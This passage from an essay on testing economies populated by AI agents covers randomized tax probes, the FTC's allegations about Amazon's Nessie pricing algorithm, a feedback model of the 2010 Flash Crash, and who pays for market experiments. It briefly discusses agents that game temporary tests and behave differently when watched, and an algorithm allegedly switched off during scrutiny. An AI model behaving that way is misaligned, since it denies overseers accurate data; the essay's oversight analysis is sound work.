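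A ride-sharing platform can use longer blocks with little loss. But if the effects of an interest rate change last two years, only about 15 blocks long enough to outlast them fit into 31 years. AI agents may also create interference between markets that used to be separate. An agent that compares prices in every city can move its purchases as soon as one city becomes cheaper, so the 100 markets would no longer be 100 independent tests.

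### Agents that respond to the test

People and AI agents may respond very differently to a temporary change than to a lasting one. Suppose a government adds a 2 percent tax on detergent in randomly chosen weeks. A shopping agent that can wait a few days buys in the untaxed weeks, and sales in taxed weeks fall by half. A permanent tax might reduce sales by only 1 percent, because there would be no untaxed week to wait for. Keeping the schedule secret doesn't solve this, because the agent sees the tax as soon as it checks the price. Taxing for several months at a time would help, but it would make the experiment longer.

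Secrecy is more useful against agents that behave differently when someone is watching. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of something similar in a lawsuit over a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie. According to the complaint, Amazon began testing the algorithm in 2010 to see whether other online stores tracked its prices (Insurance Journal, 2023). The algorithm allegedly identified products for which Amazon expected other stores to follow a price rise, raised those prices, and kept them high if the others followed (Hadero, 2023, *Amazon collected $1 billion in extra profits using algorithm*).

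If the FTC's allegations about Amazon's Nessie pricing algorithm are true, a private company probed the market and shoppers paid for the experiment. The FTC alleges that Nessie brought Amazon more than $1 billion in excess profit and, in 2018 alone, set prices for items that shoppers viewed more than 400 million times. It also says that Amazon turned Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, and kept it off during periods of outside scrutiny. If so, data collected in those periods would come from a market without Nessie. A regulator would get more accurate data by collecting it at random times, without notice.

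Amazon rejects this account. Its spokesman Tim Doyle said the FTC "grossly" mischaracterises an old algorithm meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. He added that Amazon ran it for a few years on a subset of products, that it didn't work as intended, and that the company scrapped it several years ago.

The FTC's allegations have not yet gone to trial. Judge John Chun let the agency's case proceed in 2024 but dismissed a few of the states' claims, according to Fortune (2024). In March 2025, Law360 reported the final dismissal of New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's claims over a "price hike project", apparently Nessie. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that both sides answered each other's pretrial requests on 25 November 2026, with replies due on 23 December. A trial without a jury is scheduled for 29 March 2027, although Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs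 Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to keep that date.

### How one order can set off a crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Tomašev and colleagues treat this *Flash Crash* as a warning for agent economies, because a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the real economy if their sandbox is permeable.

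US regulators traced the start of the 2010 flash crash to a trader who used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other algorithms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

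A simple model shows why such a loop can be harmless one day and dangerous the next. Let V be the volume per minute, V₀ the volume without the program, and m the number of trades that follow from each contract the program sells, including the sale itself:

V(t+1) = V₀ + 0.09·m·V(t)

With m = 5, the volume settles at 1.8 times its normal level. With m = 15, it grows by about 35 percent a minute until something stops it. Someone who tested the program on a calm day would have seen nothing alarming. Watching individual traders might not have helped either, since Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found that the high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell.

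Overseers can limit this danger by increasing a probe in stages, much as safe switching limits each change of controller. This takes longer because small probes provide little information. In the interest-rate example, four quarters at 0.25 points, four at 0.5 and seven at 1 would reach the required accuracy in 15 quarters instead of 8. The early warning seems worth the delay. But small probes on calm days can't show what happens under stress, so overseers also need a way to stop quickly. In 2010, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading was enough for prices to steady and begin to recover.

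### Who may probe, and who pays

Regulators have experimented on markets before. In 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended some limits on short selling for about a thousand stocks and compared them with the rest. In 2016, it began a two-year test of larger minimum price steps for the shares of about 1,200 smaller companies. But in 2020 a federal appeals court struck down its planned experiment with stock-exchange fees, ruling that Congress had not authorised the agency to impose such costs on exchanges merely to gather data.

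A company can change prices on its own platform without approval from Congress. A few companies may therefore learn how AI agents respond, while regulators have to rely on ordinary records. Requiring companies to share the results of their experiments would reduce this gap without adding new probes.

The people who bear the cost of a probe usually have no say in it. In a quarter when a probe raises interest rates by one point, a household with a variable-rate loan of $300,000 pays $750 more. Random changes in both directions even out over time, but that doesn't help a family that can't make this quarter's payment. Overseers could compensate households that lose out. They could also announce in advance who is running the experiment, how long it will last and what would end it, while keeping the random schedule secret.

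The conditions for ending an experiment should cover its effects on people as well as on total output. If household spending is 70 percent of GDP, a 5 percent fall in it lowers GDP by 3.5 percent, which would be obvious. If trade among AI firms had reduced the household share to 10 percent, the same fall would lower GDP by only 0.5 percent, less than the ordinary quarterly noise in the earlier example. Overseers who watched only GDP could miss the harm and let the experiment continue.

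A partly separate market for AI agents could also contain the damage. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents is less likely to spread. They concede that a completely isolated market would be useless, because agents eventually have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. The more isolated the market is, the less an experiment inside it would reveal about the wider economy.

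Experiments are least risky while agents make few purchases, because a failed test affects far fewer people when agents account for 1 percent of sales than when they account for half. But sellers have little reason to adapt to 1 percent of their customers, so overseers would learn little from early tests about a market in which most buyers are agents. They could still learn whether an automatic pause works in time and whether companies promptly report changes to their agents, and they would need to know both before attempting a larger probe.
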